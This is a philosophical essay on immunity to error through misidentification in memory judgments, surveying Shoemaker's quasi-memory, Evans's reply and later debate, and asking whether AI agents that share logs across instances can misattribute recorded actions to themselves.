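# Immunity to error through misidentification and agents that remember what other instances did

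## What the immunity claim says, and what an agent's memory is

Immunity to error through misidentification, or IEM, is a property that many philosophers ascribe to some of the judgments people make about themselves. A person who makes such a judgment can be mistaken about what is true of them, but they cannot be right that it is true of someone and mistaken only about who that is. The idea comes from the Blue Book, a set of notes that Ludwig Wittgenstein dictated to students in Cambridge in 1933–34. Sydney Shoemaker named and defined it in 1968, and philosophers have argued ever since about which judgments have the property, including those based on memory.

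Suppose a woman says that she locked the back door last night, and she remembers turning the key. It would be strange to ask her, "Are you sure it was you who did that?" One could sensibly ask whether the lock caught, or whether she is thinking of the night before, but if she really remembers turning the key, there seems to be no further question about who turned it. Now suppose a software agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on a computer, has been working on a company's database. Its log contains an entry for the deletion of a table, and it reports, "I deleted the table." Here an engineer could reasonably ask the same question, because four copies of the agent may have been running that night and writing to the same log, and the entry may come from one of the other three.

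### Two uses of "I"

Wittgenstein distinguished two uses of the word "I" (and "my"). He called one the use as object, as in "My arm is broken", "I have grown six inches" and "I have a bump on my forehead". He called the other the use as subject, as in "I have toothache", "I see so-and-so" and "I think it will rain". In the object cases, the speaker has to recognise a particular person and can get it wrong. After an accident, for example, a man might feel a pain in his arm, see a broken arm beside him and think it is his when it is his neighbour's. With toothache there is nobody to recognise, and Wittgenstein thought it would be nonsense to ask the sufferer whether he is sure that he is the one in pain. He compared the two cases to a pinball machine, where the game provides for the player failing to score but not for the balls failing to come up after a coin is inserted.

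He then drew a much stronger conclusion, that "I have pain" is no more a statement about a particular person than a moan is. According to Coliva and Palmira's survey of the debate, *Immunity to Error Through Misidentification* (2024), Elizabeth Anscombe went further in 1975 and denied that "I" ever refers to anything, likening it to the "it" in "it's raining". But Shoemaker and the Oxford philosopher Gareth Evans, whose disagreement over memory shaped later work, both held that "I" does refer to the speaker and that the immunity needs some other explanation.

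Scholars dispute whether Wittgenstein held the thesis. Wiseman (2019), in *The Misidentification of Immunity to Error through Misidentification*, argues that the Blue Book contains no version of it, and that the famous passage is part of a challenge to accounts that begin from two uses of "I". *Wittgenstein and Immunity to Error Through Misidentification*, a reply that the journal *Philosophy* accepted in November 2025, defends the usual reading, partly because nothing in the passage indicates that Wittgenstein was distancing himself from the distinction.

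### Shoemaker's definition

Shoemaker's 1968 paper "Self-Reference and Self-Awareness" turned the contrast into a definition. A statement "a is φ" is open to error through misidentification, relative to the term "a", if a speaker who knows that some particular thing is φ could say "a is φ" and do so "because, and only because" he wrongly takes that thing to be a. Otherwise, the statement is immune.

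Merlo's *Three Questions About Immunity to Error Through Misidentification* gives an example of the error. A man who looks very like Paul McCartney is crossing the street, and an onlooker thinks that Paul McCartney is crossing the street. The onlooker is right that somebody is crossing and wrong only about who it is.

The same thing can happen with "I", and in memory. In *Persons and Their Pasts*, Shoemaker (1970) describes someone who says "I blushed when Jones made that remark" because he remembers seeing a blushing face in a mirror, which he took to be his own. If the face was his twin's, his statement may be false even if he remembers every detail accurately. The case is different for someone who says "I shouted that Johnson should be impeached" because he remembers shouting it. He may misremember, and may have only muttered. But on the view that opens Shoemaker's paper, which he later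 qualifies, if the man remembers the incident fully and accurately, he cannot be mistaken in thinking that he was the one who shouted.

A judgment about one's own past, "I was F", is immune when made on given grounds if those grounds cannot yield knowledge that someone was F while the judger is wrong only about who. This is a little looser than Shoemaker's wording, which requires knowledge about a particular person, a difference he noticed himself. Suppose Jones says "You are a fool" and a bystander wrongly thinks that Jones is talking to him. The bystander knows that Jones called someone a fool, but does not know this about any particular person, so Shoemaker did not count the case as misidentification. James Pryor later did count such errors, and called them wh-misidentification. The looser wording is more useful for agents because an entry in a shared log may establish that some copy of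 the program did something without identifying which copy.

Immunity to misidentification does not require the word "I". Shoemaker corrected his earlier paper on this point in 1970. If De Gaulle says "De Gaulle intends to remove France from NATO" and uses the name to refer to himself, his statement is as safe from misidentification as if he had said "I". It is not as safe if he first has to find out whether the name is his. Ismael, in *Immunity to Error as an Artefact of Transition Between Representational Media*, points out that she can move safely from feeling a headache to "I have a headache", but less safely to "JI has a headache", because with amnesia she might not know that she is JI. Agents often run under labels such as "worker-3". An agent that uses its label to mean itself is as safe from misidentification as De Gaulle, but one that comes across "worker-3" in a record may, like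 the amnesiac, not know that the label is its own.

### Grounds, mistakes and the word "cannot"

Immunity belongs to a judgment together with its grounds, though philosophers often call the statement itself immune. The same words can be immune on one occasion and open to error on another. "My legs are crossed" is immune when the speaker feels the position of his legs from within, but not when he is looking in a mirror, because the legs he sees may be Fred's. Ismael makes the same point with headaches, since a person who learns of a headache from a brain scan may be looking at somebody else's scan. Coliva and Palmira use "grounds" to mean whatever explains why the person came to the judgment, which need not be a premise in conscious reasoning. For example, someone can look across a room and simply judge that Alice is reading *Infinite Jest*. If asked why, they would still say that a person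 is reading the book and that the person is Alice.

On Shoemaker's account, a judgment based on memory has the same immunity to misidentification, or lack of it, as the original judgment. If a man could not have been wrong at the time about who was shouting, he cannot be wrong about it later when he remembers the shout. If he saw a blush in a mirror, he could have misidentified who was blushing, and he still could when he remembers it. Immunity carries over only if the later judgment rests on memory. Someone who has forgotten the meeting and finds "I shouted" in a diary has new grounds, and if the diary turns out to be his brother's, he has misidentified the shouter. Shoemaker distinguishes diaries and photographs from memory because people use them as present evidence from which to infer what happened.

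Immune judgments can still be wrong. The man who feels that his legs are crossed may only have one calf resting against the other knee. Morgan (2018), in *Thinking about the body as subject*, mentions a person who mistakes an itch for a pain. In such cases the predicate is wrong, but there is no doubt about whose leg or itch it is. Morgan adds that if immunity amounted to infallibility, the notion would have little point, since infallibility is the older and much simpler idea.

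A judgment can also be true and still rest on a misidentification. In a variant of Merlo's street scene, the onlooker sees the lookalike in a red shirt and thinks "Paul McCartney is wearing a red shirt", while the real McCartney, somewhere else, happens to be wearing one too. The judgment is true only by luck, because the onlooker has still mistaken the lookalike for McCartney. A false "I did it", in turn, is not always a misidentification. Merlo imagines someone who hears from a trusted friend that Al Pacino and Harrison Ford are the same man and that Ford starred in *The Lion King*, and who concludes that Pacino did. Merlo does not count this as misidentification, since the film is animated and nobody starred in it. An agent that reports deleting a table that nobody deleted makes the same kind of mistake, because there is no one who deleted it for the agent to misidentify. Anyone who collects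 cases of agents claiming actions they did not take has to separate those in which nobody took the action from those in which another agent did.

The "cannot" in the immunity claim can be stronger or weaker. Logical immunity means the error is impossible in every situation, while de facto immunity means only that the circumstances that would produce it do not arise. A child who grows up in a house without mirrors never takes another child's reflection for her own, but she might if there were a mirror in the hall. Toothache seems different, and *Wittgenstein and Immunity to Error Through Misidentification* explains why with two examples from the Blue Book. One can conceive of feeling pain in a tooth in another man's mouth, although human bodies do not allow it. But nothing would count as feeling another man's toothache, because a toothache belongs to whoever feels it.

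According to Coliva and Palmira, Wittgenstein, Anscombe, Shoemaker and Evans all took judgments like "I have a toothache" to be logically immune when they rest on introspection. They also report wide agreement today that first-person memory judgments have some immunity, though perhaps only de facto. Evans held that memory's immunity is logical, but Shoemaker came to think it is only de facto, because there could be creatures with "quasi-memories", which are like memories except that they may derive from someone else's past. De facto immunity lasts only as long as the circumstances that protect it, and an agent's circumstances differ from a person's.

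### What an agent has to go on

An agent is built around a language model, which consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure that uses them to turn a text into a likely continuation. Training fixes the weights, and ordinary use does not change them. The model's context is the text it processes to produce its next output, including the instructions, the earlier messages and the record of any tools the agent has used. An instance is one running copy of the model with its own context. A company can run thousands of instances at once on the same weights. If they also have the same settings, they differ only in their contexts, apart from some randomness in word selection.

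A model by itself only produces text. The program around it, the harness, assembles the context, runs commands and stores the records. Suppose the model outputs a request to delete a table. The harness runs the command, adds the request and its result to the record, and passes the record back to the model, which produces the next output. Every message carries a role tag: "system" for standing instructions, "user" for whoever set the task, "tool" for results, and "assistant" for the model's own role. When the model then outputs "I deleted the table", its ground is an assistant message a few lines up that contains the request. There is no second, private trace of having made it. (Services often keep intermediate calculations in a cache to save time, but they could work these out again from the same text.)

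Even within one session, an instance's past reaches it as text. A language model keeps nothing from a past session except what a person or program stores and puts back into its context, or what is retained in its weights through further training. Many harnesses therefore keep a memory in files or a database. The agent adds notes to it in one session, and the harness loads them in the next. Training is less targeted, since it may combine transcripts from many sessions, and every instance uses the resulting weights.

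On larger jobs, an instance often uses the harness to start other instances, called subagents, to do part of the work. Each subagent has its own context and usually sends back a report, which the harness adds to the first instance's record. Harnesses can also hand a half-finished task from one agent to another, start several instances from a single history, or replace a long record with a summary. In each of these cases, an instance's context may include an account of something that another instance did.

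It is disputed whether a model can know or remember anything in the sense that people do, but the problem arises either way. It arises whenever an agent's report rests on grounds that reliably establish what happened but may leave open who did it. It is harder to say what kind of grounds a log provides. Like the diary, a log is a written record, and someone else may have written it. But most of an agent's own past reaches it only in this form, and the agent can continue from the last line without first treating the log as evidence and drawing a conclusion about itself.

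Can an agent correctly judge from its record that some instance did something, and be wrong only in reporting that instance as itself? If so, does this count against the claim that memory is immune to this kind of error, or does it show only that reading a record is different from remembering?

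## Shoemaker's argument that memory is immune only in fact

Nobody would seriously ask the woman who remembers locking the back door whether it was she who locked it. In "Persons and Their Pasts", Shoemaker agrees that the question is idle, but argues that it is idle only because of the way human memory happens to work. He does not number his steps, but they run like this:

1. A person remembers an event only if that same person was aware of it when it happened.
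2. Memory owes its immunity to this requirement. If someone remembers doing a thing, it follows that he did it.
3. The requirement may be no more than a rule for using the word "remember". If so, there could be a state, quasi-remembering, that is like remembering in other respects but does not obey the rule.
4. To be as much like a memory as possible, a quasi-memory must come from somebody's past awareness of the event, through the kind of causal chain that produces memories.
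5. Such chains could branch or merge, and so link one person's past to another person's present.
6. Someone could then have an accurate quasi-memory of doing what another person did. If he said "I did it", he would be wrong only about who.
7. Judgments about one's own past are therefore not logically immune.
8. In our world the chains do not branch or merge, so the error does not arise. The immunity is de facto.

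### A rule about the word "remember"

Shoemaker calls the requirement in the first step the previous awareness condition. It concerns memories of events, not of facts. Someone who learned at school that Caesar invaded Britain can remember that he did, but cannot remember the invasion. Shoemaker allows that he remembers Kennedy's assassination in a loose sense, but he does not remember Kennedy being shot, only hearing about it.

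The person who remembers an event may have to be the one who was aware of it only because of what the word "memory" means. The philosopher Paul Grice held in 1941 that people can remember only their own experiences, and noticed that this would be trivial if "memory" simply meant knowledge of one's own past experiences. Knowledge of other people's pasts might then be like memory in every important respect without being called memory, just as a family friend can do everything for a child that an uncle does without being called an uncle, because an uncle has to be a relative.

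If such knowledge were possible, the rule that a person can remember only his own actions would not help a man who was unsure about his past. Any action he remembered would have to be his own, but he could still ask whether he was remembering it or only quasi-remembering it, which amounts to asking whether the action was his.

### Quasi-memory from the inside

Someone quasi-remembers an event if his present knowledge of it corresponds to the awareness that somebody had of it at the time. As with memory, he must not have inferred this knowledge from records or other present evidence. Ordinary remembering is the special case in which he himself had that awareness.

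A quasi-memory of an action can match either the agent's awareness of doing it or an observer's awareness of seeing it done. Suppose a woman locks the back door while her husband watches from across the kitchen. A quasi-memory that matches her awareness is of the action "from the inside", and one that matches his is "from the outside". People remember from the inside only what they themselves did, but the husband might quasi-remember turning the key even though his wife turned it. She might also quasi-remember her own action as he saw it. If he then says "I locked the door", his quasi-memory may be accurate in every detail, and he is wrong only about who locked it. Shoemaker extends the point to pains, thoughts and decisions. A man could quasi-remember deciding to sell a house and be mistaken only in thinking that the decision was his.

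As defined so far, a quasi-memory only has to match somebody's past awareness, and this requirement is too weak. Suppose a man quasi-remembers an explosion in New York. Nobody can rule out that there is, or once was, an exact duplicate of New York somewhere in the universe, and an explosion there would match just as well. The duplicate doesn't matter for ordinary memory, because the man has never been near it. But his quasi-memory may match the awareness of someone who has been there, so he cannot say where the explosion happened.

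Shoemaker therefore also requires a causal chain, continuous in space and time, from somebody's awareness of the event to the present state. The chain must also be of the right kind. If a man tells a friend about something he saw, forgets it completely and then hears the story back from the friend, his experience is a cause of what he now knows, but he does not remember it. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) gives a harder case. A climber falls and loses consciousness, and his companion later tells him what the companion shouted just before the fall. Years later, the climber seems to remember hearing the shout. He did hear it, and the apparent memory is accurate, but Parfit denies that it is a memory because it came from the companion's account.

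Shoemaker gives no general account of the right kind of chain, which he calls "M-type". He says only that it should resemble the chain behind real memories as closely as possible while sometimes running from one person to another.

### Splits, mergers and transfusions

If the chains never branch or merge, everyone's quasi-memories come from their own past, and quasi-remembering is just remembering. But people might sometimes split in two, as amoebas do. Suppose Jones splits, and both resulting men quasi-remember from the inside what Jones did. They cannot both be Jones, since they are two people and he was one, and neither has a better claim. Each can say that if anyone now alive is Jones, he is, but neither can conclude that he did something just from quasi-remembering it.

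People might also fuse. If Brown and Smith became one person, that person would quasi-remember from the inside what each of them did, perhaps at the same hour in different towns. Shoemaker sees serious objections to identifying the resulting person with either man, though again nobody else alive has a better claim to be Brown or Smith.

Splitting and fusing are awkward examples of misidentification, because it is unclear whether the person who did the remembered action still exists, and what "I" refers to after a split is also unclear. A third example avoids these problems. Shoemaker imagines that the body stores memories as a chemical code in the blood, so that a patient who has a transfusion sometimes acquires a few of the donor's memories. The patient and the donor are clearly still the people they were. Suppose the patient quasi-remembers swimming across a lake and says "I swam across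 it", when in fact the donor did. The patient is right that someone swam across the lake, but he misidentifies the swimmer as himself.

Even the patient has some reason to presume that what he quasi-remembers doing was his own action. Shoemaker argues that the patient must have more quasi-memories from his own history than from any one donor's, since otherwise the donor's history would be the main one and his own secondary. Without evidence to the contrary, then, the patient may think it more likely that he did the thing than that any other given person did. This does not show that he probably did it. Suppose that 30 in every 100 of his quasi-memories come from his own past, and 10 from each of seven donors. A quasi-memory picked at random is three times as likely to be his own as to be any particular donor's, but there is a 70% chance that it is somebody else's.

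Quasi-memory can also combine the actions of different people into what seems like one person's past. In one of Shoemaker's examples, a person does one thing while quasi-remembering something that someone else did a moment before. Anyone who later quasi-remembers that person's state of mind will seem to remember the two actions as a single sequence, and may wrongly conclude that one person did both. Parfit gives a similar example with thoughts. A machine on Earth scans a man without destroying him and builds an exact replica of him on Mars. Just before the scan, the man thinks, "Snow is falling." The replica wakes up, seems to remember having just thought this, and goes on, "So it must be cold." He believes he had both thoughts, but he had only the second.

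A merger does not always lead to error. Parfit (1971), in *Personal Identity*, imagines a man who can disconnect the two halves of his brain at will. Near the end of a maths exam he sees two ways to tackle the last problem, so he divides his mind, works on one with each hand, and then reunites his mind to write out the better result. He now remembers doing two calculations, each while unaware of doing the other. On Parfit's view, these memories are correct because both calculations were his. He had one body throughout, and his mind was soon whole again. If the halves had gone into separate bodies and lived at opposite ends of the earth, Parfit would count two people, and a later merger would have produced someone who remembered what two people had done.

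### Why people are still immune

As far as Shoemaker knew, none of this happens to human beings, and no one has needed to suppose that it does. In our world all quasi-remembering is remembering, so when a man remembers shouting and says "I shouted", his statement is de facto immune to error through misidentification.

Shoemaker thinks the error is peculiar even where it is possible. When someone says "John saw a canary" and it was not John, he either mistook another man for John at the time or did so later, from what he remembered of the man. Someone who quasi-remembers seeing a canary and wrongly says "I saw a canary" has not carried over a mistake made when the canary was seen, nor has he identified himself by a remembered feature. His error can only come from the false belief that the chain behind his quasi-memory has not branched. People seldom think about that belief, and they have no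 reason to as long as it is true of everyone.

The same style of argument applies beyond memory, to judgments about one's own body. Morgan points out that a person could feel that his knees are crossed because he is connected to someone else's body, or seem to be standing in front of a tree because he is receiving visual information through someone else's eyes. If the mere possibility of such a connection removes logical immunity, then no judgment about one's own body is logically immune, however directly one makes it. But Morgan denies that these cases involve misidentification.

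### The answer to Butler

Quasi-memory also had a use in the debate over what makes someone the same person over time. John Locke had suggested that memory does. Bishop Joseph Butler objected in the eighteenth century that this is circular, because consciousness of personal identity presupposes personal identity. In the modern version of the objection, to establish that Smith really remembers robbing a bank, one must first establish that Smith was the robber. Explaining identity by memory would then be like partly defining "red" by saying that if someone knows a thing is red, it is red.

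Quasi-memory lets Shoemaker avoid the circle. An investigator could trace Smith's quasi-memory back to the robbery without first deciding whether Smith was the robber. If the causal chain has not branched, it follows that he was. Shoemaker applies this to a brain transplant. Surgeons put Brown's brain into Robinson's body, and the man who wakes up, "Brownson", makes memory claims that fit Brown's past. There is good reason to think that Brown's experiences caused these apparent memories, since Brownson has Brown's brain, and that nobody else's memories come from Brown in the same way. Shoemaker can therefore conclude that Brownson is Brown without having assumed it.

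Parfit builds a larger theory on the same idea. People forget most of what they do, so he appeals to overlapping chains of quasi-memories, along with other connections such as the one between an intention and the act that carries it out. He suggests that the connections over a day are strong enough if there are at least half as many as there are over a day in the life of nearly any actual person. On this theory, a few quasi-memories of someone else's life do not change who a person is.

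Philosophers still dispute whether this answers Butler. Buford (2009), in *Memory, Quasi-Memory, and Pseudo-Quasi-Memory*, criticises John McDowell's argument that even the more recent theories are open to the same kind of objection. The dispute also bears on immunity, because quasi-memory helps against Butler only if a person can quasi-remember doing something without being the one who did it. If that is possible, "I did it" has no logical guarantee when it rests on a quasi-memory. Anyone who insists that memory is logically immune will therefore find it harder to answer Butler in this way.

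### Jane's memories of Venice

The best-known example of quasi-memory is Parfit's. Jane agrees to let surgeons copy into her brain some of Paul's memory traces, the changes in brain cells that preserve his experiences. She wakes with vivid apparent memories of walking across a marble-paved square and seeing a white church across the water. She has never been to Italy, but she recognises the church from photographs as San Giorgio in Venice, a city Paul often visits. She also seems to remember a flash of lightning that forked and struck both the bell tower and the red funnel of a tugboat. Paul remembers this too, and has kept the newspaper that reported it. Parfit concludes that Jane should not dismiss her apparent memory as a delusion, because it accurately represents how the lightning looked to Paul.

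Jane's apparent memories may still come to her as if she had been the one in the square, but Parfit argues that she need not believe she was. People ordinarily believe that their memories are of their own past. He calls this a "separable belief", which they hold automatically only because they never receive anyone else's memories. Sometimes the content of a memory will show whose past it is, as when Jane seems to remember shaving a beard and seeing Paul's face in the mirror. At other times she may clearly remember hearing a tune but not know whether she or Paul heard it. Roache (2006), in *A defence of quasi-memory*, makes the same distinction for actions. From a quasi-memory of doing something, one can infer that somebody did it, but not whether that person was oneself.

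A single memory might not survive a transplant. According to *Further thoughts on memory*, a reply to several critics, Marya Schechtman holds that a memory's content depends partly on the rest of the person's psychology, so some of it must be lost in a transplant. The paper argues that content depends instead on a person's relations to their surroundings, and cites cases like Parfit's in which a person divides. Those cases do seem to avoid Schechtman's problem, since each of the two resulting people inherits a whole mind, including the psychology she thinks the memory's content depends on.

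Jane knows about the operation, so she makes no mistake. *Remember me?* (Salje 2024) describes a case in which someone does make one. Surgeons graft a memory trace from Earl's brain onto Larry's. Larry, who has never been to Barcelona, wakes with the impression of sunlight streaming through the windows of the Sagrada Familia and judges that he was there. This is a misidentification only if Larry knows that someone was there. Parfit says that Jane must know roughly how her quasi-memories arose if they are to give her knowledge of Paul's experiences, and Larry seems not to know how his arose. Evans rejected Shoemaker's argument, holding that memory always presents the past as one's own, so a transplant would produce only an illusion about oneself.

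Shoemaker's argument therefore needs someone with Jane's knowledge who makes Larry's mistake. The most likely candidate is a patient in a world where memory transfusions are common and quasi-memories are reliable. He knows that what he quasi-remembers happened to somebody, and that it may have been a donor, but in this case he wrongly concludes that it happened to him.

### Where branching is ordinary

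Shoemaker was unsure how seriously to take worlds in which people often split. He thought the concept of a person might have to change in them, and pride, fear and remorse along with it. He could not believe that someone who quasi-remembers a cruel action from the inside would lose all tendency to feel remorse after learning that, because of a split, someone else quasi-remembers it too.

The argument about immunity depends on whether the chains branch and merge, not on how those questions are answered. It implies that where branching and merging are ordinary, memory should lose its de facto immunity, and some of those who say "I did it" on the basis of an accurate quasi-memory should be wrong only about who did it. Someone who has only ever had their own past to remember should not make this error just because their memory is bad. The error should be most common among those who receive many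 quasi-memories from others with nothing in them to show whose they were. Branching and merging are ordinary for AI agents that start from a shared history or take over one another's records, provided those records are enough like memory.

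## Evans's reply and the dispute since

Larry's judgment that he was in the Sagrada Familia is a misidentification only if the memory he received from Earl lets him know that someone was there. Evans's argument in chapter 7 of *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) implies that it does not. On his view, Larry is much like a man who seems to remember a childhood holiday that never took place. Larry's impression happens to match an episode in Earl's life, but he has not learned about Earl's life from it.

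### Knowledge without an identification

Evans distinguished two ways of knowing something about a particular person or thing. Knowledge that a is F is identification-dependent if it results from knowing that b is F and that a is b. Otherwise, it is identification-free. For example, if a party guest sees a man in a blue coat carrying a gun, recognises him as Sam, and concludes that Sam is carrying a gun, the guest's knowledge is identification-dependent. Brinck, in *Self-Identification and Self-Reference*, notes that Evans also used "identification-free" in a narrower sense, which requires the knowledge to come from a way of getting information from the thing itself. This excludes thoughts that pick out their object only by description, such as a thought about whoever is the tallest spy.

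A man who feels from within that his legs are crossed has identification-free knowledge, meaning that he does not first learn that somebody's legs are crossed and then work out whose they are. On Evans's view, having this information consists in its seeming to him that his own legs are crossed, so he cannot be mistaken about whose legs they are.

Evans said the same of memory. An apparent memory of doing something, he wrote, is "necessarily an apparent memory of oneself" doing it. Shoemaker had defined quasi-memory to leave open whose past it comes from, but Salje explains that Evans thought a definition could not settle what people's memories represent. Shoemaker had argued that memory seems immune only because of a rule about the word "remember". Evans in effect accused Shoemaker of his own verbal trick, inventing a word for a neutral state and then assuming that someone like Larry would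 be in it.

Evans's premise is plausible. Salje reports that even philosophers who think memory is open to misidentification tend to accept that memories present the past as one's own, and that psychologists often treat this as the difference between remembering events and knowing facts. But Evans needs the premise to be necessarily true. Klein and Nichols, in *Memory and the Sense of Personal Identity*, describe a patient who accurately remembered scenes from his past, but whose memories did not feel like his own. He was remembering his own life, so he had no quasi-memories in the troublesome sense. But if the feeling that a memory is one's own can disappear while the rest of the memory survives, that feeling may not be part of what the memory represents.

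It is also unclear how strong an immunity Evans meant to claim. Brinck reads him as allowing that information could reach a person by a deviant route, and so claiming immunity only under "normal" conditions. Brinck objects that it is unclear which conditions are normal, and that defining them as those in which immunity holds would be circular. If "normal" just means that people's memories come from their own pasts, Evans's position starts to look like Shoemaker's de facto immunity.

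But Evans treated some of the abnormal cases differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Self-Consciousness*, he held that if someone's introspective information came from one person and their bodily experience from another, their "I" would refer to nobody, even though they would seem to be thinking about themselves. Since their thought would be about nobody, they could not be mistaking one person for another. It is less clear that this would apply to Larry, since only one of his memories comes from Earl.

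### A shot in the dark

People who misidentify someone can usually fall back on something they still know. If the guest learns that the man in the blue coat is not Sam, he still knows that somebody is carrying a gun. Now suppose Larry's wife uses his old passports to convince him that he has never been to Spain. He could say, "Well, someone was in the Sagrada Familia," and be right, but Evans called this sort of retreat a "shot in the dark".

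Morgan explains that Larry is unlikely to consider that the memory might be someone else's. Even if he did, his impression would give him no reason to believe it, since he might just as well have dreamed the visit or seen the building in a film. If he guessed that the memory was someone else's, he would be right but would not know it. Parfit's Jane, who knows about her operation, can make the inference that Roache allows, from a quasi-memory to "somebody did it", but Larry cannot.

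*Immunity to wh-misidentification* (McGlynn 2020) sets out another of Evans's arguments, as James Pryor understands it. The guest can think "that man is Sam" because he can see the man. Larry has never met Earl, and having one of Earl's memories does not normally enable him to think about Earl in particular. He therefore cannot hold the false belief that he is that man, which a mistake like the guest's would require. Philosophers who side with Shoemaker have had to look for a kind of misidentification that does not require this belief.

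### An identity in the background

Annalisa Coliva, Crispin Wright and Manuel García-Carpintero have argued that a judgment can depend on an identity that is not among the reasons for it. Wright (2012), in *Reflections on François Recanati’s ‘Immunity to error through misidentification’*, gives an example. In Washington Square Park, he sees a tall woman in the distance in a huge red hat, takes her for his Aunt Lillian, and judges that Aunt Lillian is wearing an extraordinary hat. If the woman is somebody else, he has made the same sort of mistake as the guest. If she is instead standing a few feet away, he sees, without inferring it, that his aunt is wearing the hat. He could still be wrong about who she is, because she might be a twin sister of his aunt's whom he has never heard of.

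Wright wants to explain how the identity comes in without treating everyday observations like this as hidden inferences. He compares it to what he takes for granted when he looks out of the window and sees a jay in the apple tree. His reason for thinking there is a jay is that he can see it. He also believes that his eyes are working and that nobody has painted the scene on the glass. He need not have checked these things, since any check would rest on further unchecked assumptions. But if he seriously doubted them, he could not go on believing in the jay just because he seemed to see one. These beliefs are background presuppositions of his judgment, and so is "This woman is Aunt Lillian." His experience cannot establish this identity, because the twin would look exactly the same.

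On this account, "I am the person this memory comes from" is a background presupposition of every judgment a person makes about his past from memory. A man who remembers being in Scotland five years ago does not reason from the identity, and if asked how he knew he was there, he would just say that he remembered. Evans was therefore right that the identity is not one of the man's grounds. Coliva argues that Shoemaker was also right, because the judgment still depends on the identity, which might be false. Her test is whether the man, if he is rational and understands the question, could come to doubt whether he was the person the memory came from and still rationally believe, from memory, that he was in Scotland. He clearly could not, so the identity is a background presupposition of his belief.

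Wright concludes that "my legs are crossed" is not immune, even when a person feels it from within, if immunity has to follow from the judgment and its grounds alone. He says the judgment presupposes that the sensation comes from the person's own body, and that judgments from memory rest on the same kind of presupposition. He adds that if people had to reckon with sensations from other people's bodies, they might need evidence that a sensation came from their own. By the same reasoning, a patient in Shoemaker's world of memory transfusions might need evidence that a memory came from his own past, which the man who remembers Scotland can take for granted.

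### The skunk in the garden

Pryor defended Shoemaker differently in 1999, by describing an error that involves no false belief about identity, even in the background. A gardener smells a skunk and sees several animals rummaging. None of them has a skunk's white stripes, but he believes some skunks lack them. He goes closer, sniffs, and decides the smallest animal is a skunk. In fact there are several skunks in the garden, and the small animal is not one of them.

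The gardener can tell from the smell that there is a skunk in the garden. The smell and what he sees also lead him to believe that this particular animal is a skunk. When he learns that it isn't, he still knows that there is a skunk about, because the smell came from real ones. Unlike the guest, who could see the armed man all along, the gardener never had a particular skunk in mind that he confused with the small animal. He chose the wrong animal when he went from "there is a skunk" to "that one is a skunk".

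Pryor called this which-object misidentification, or wh-misidentification, and gave three conditions for it:

1. A person has grounds that offer knowledge that something is F.
2. Partly on those grounds, the person is justified, or thinks they are justified, in believing that a is F.
3. But a is not F, and the grounds offer this knowledge because they come from something else that is.

Pryor thought that someone who takes a quasi-memory for a memory could meet these conditions. He described memory as a "package deal" that gives a person reason to believe both that someone did a thing and that he did it himself. Larry would be right that someone made the visit and wrong only about who it was. He cannot think about Earl in particular, but that would not stop him from meeting the conditions, since the gardener could not think about any particular skunk either.

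Coliva replied that the gardener does rely on a false identity, that this animal is the one responsible for the smell. Wright answered with a man lost in the desert who finds footprints about the size of his own, wrongly takes them to be his, and concludes that he is going round in circles. If Coliva's account applied here, the man would start from the belief that the person who made the footprints has passed this way, which is almost a tautology. McGlynn thinks it more natural to say that the man reasons to the best explanation, concluding that the footprints must be his because someone has been here and nobody else is likely to be about.

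McGlynn also objects, more simply, that the gardener has no reason to think that only one animal is responsible for the smell, so it is implausible that his reasoning includes a belief about "the animal responsible". The objection is good, and it leaves Pryor with a real kind of error that the guest's case does not illustrate. Pryor may also have been wrong about how the two kinds of error are related. *Which-Object Misidentification* argues that he should count errors like the guest's as a special case of wh-misidentification, because he held that immunity to wh-misidentification guarantees immunity to the guest's kind. That would be hard to explain if the two kinds excluded each other.

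McGlynn's own definition keeps the structure of the skunk case but drops the requirement of knowledge. The grounds must justify believing that something is F, but not that everything is F. The person must believe that a is F partly because of these grounds, and the grounds must not derive from a's being F. If the smell came from burning tyres and there was no skunk, McGlynn would still count the gardener's belief about the small animal as wh-misidentification. Merlo would presumably disagree, having denied that someone who wrongly credits Al Pacino with starring in *The Lion King* has misidentified its star.

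### Morgan's reply on background presuppositions

Morgan (2024), in *Memory without identity*, defends Evans against both proposals. He accepts that the identity passes Coliva's test, but argues that, by this test, every singular judgment (a judgment that a particular thing has a property) presupposes an identity. If someone judges "a is F" and then comes to doubt whether a is the thing whose being F led them to make the judgment, they would have to withdraw it, so by Coliva's test the judgment presupposes that a is that thing. This applies even to "I am in pain" when someone simply feels a pain, a judgment that Coliva and Wright regard as immune in the fullest sense.

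Morgan suspects that the test goes wrong because the doubt itself introduces new grounds. He illustrates this with the Warren report on the assassination of President Kennedy, which described the gunman, Lee Harvey Oswald, as an unconnected nobody and said there was only one shooter. In his example, a reader who accepts the report hears from a highly trustworthy critic that "the person who shot Kennedy was really an agent of the CIA". The reader stops believing that the gunman was a nobody but still believes that exactly one person shot Kennedy. He now has a new reason for that belief, because the critic's phrase "the person who shot Kennedy" presupposes it.

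Suppose a woman remembers being on a ship, and someone she trusts tells her, "You are not the person this memory comes from." She can no longer believe that she was on a ship. She may still be able to conclude that the person the memory comes from was on one, but only because the speaker has taken for granted that it comes from somebody, which her memory did not assure her of. Morgan therefore thinks that what she can conclude after the conversation doesn't show what her original judgment depended on. A doubt about whether her memory is working adds no such information, so he thinks the test is reliable in that case.

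He considers the reply that the doubt should leave open whether the memory comes from anyone at all. He answers that one cannot stipulate this, because the phrase "the person this memory comes from" implies that there is such a person. That is not convincing by itself, since the speaker could avoid the phrase and say, "This may not be a memory of anything you did." Morgan has a better answer to this version of the reply. The woman would then have no reason left to think that anyone was on a ship, so it is hard to see how she was right about the voyage and wrong only about who made it.

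The example of Wright's aunt avoids this difficulty, because he can see that the woman in front of him is wearing the hat, whoever she is. The woman who remembers the ship would need her memory to support "someone was on a ship" by itself, and Evans denied that it could.

### The pain and the itch

Morgan's main comparison comes from a case of Joel Smith's. In it, whenever one person is in pain, she presses a button that makes another person itch. The second person mistakes his itch for a pain and judges, "I am in pain." He is wrong, but somebody is in pain, and her pain caused his judgment.

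Morgan thinks this shows nothing interesting about introspection. The man has mistaken an itch for a pain, and it would be odd to say that he has misidentified who is in pain. But Larry's case has the same structure. Larry makes a false judgment about himself because someone else really had the property he ascribes to himself. If that is enough to make memory open to misidentification, then introspection is open to it too.

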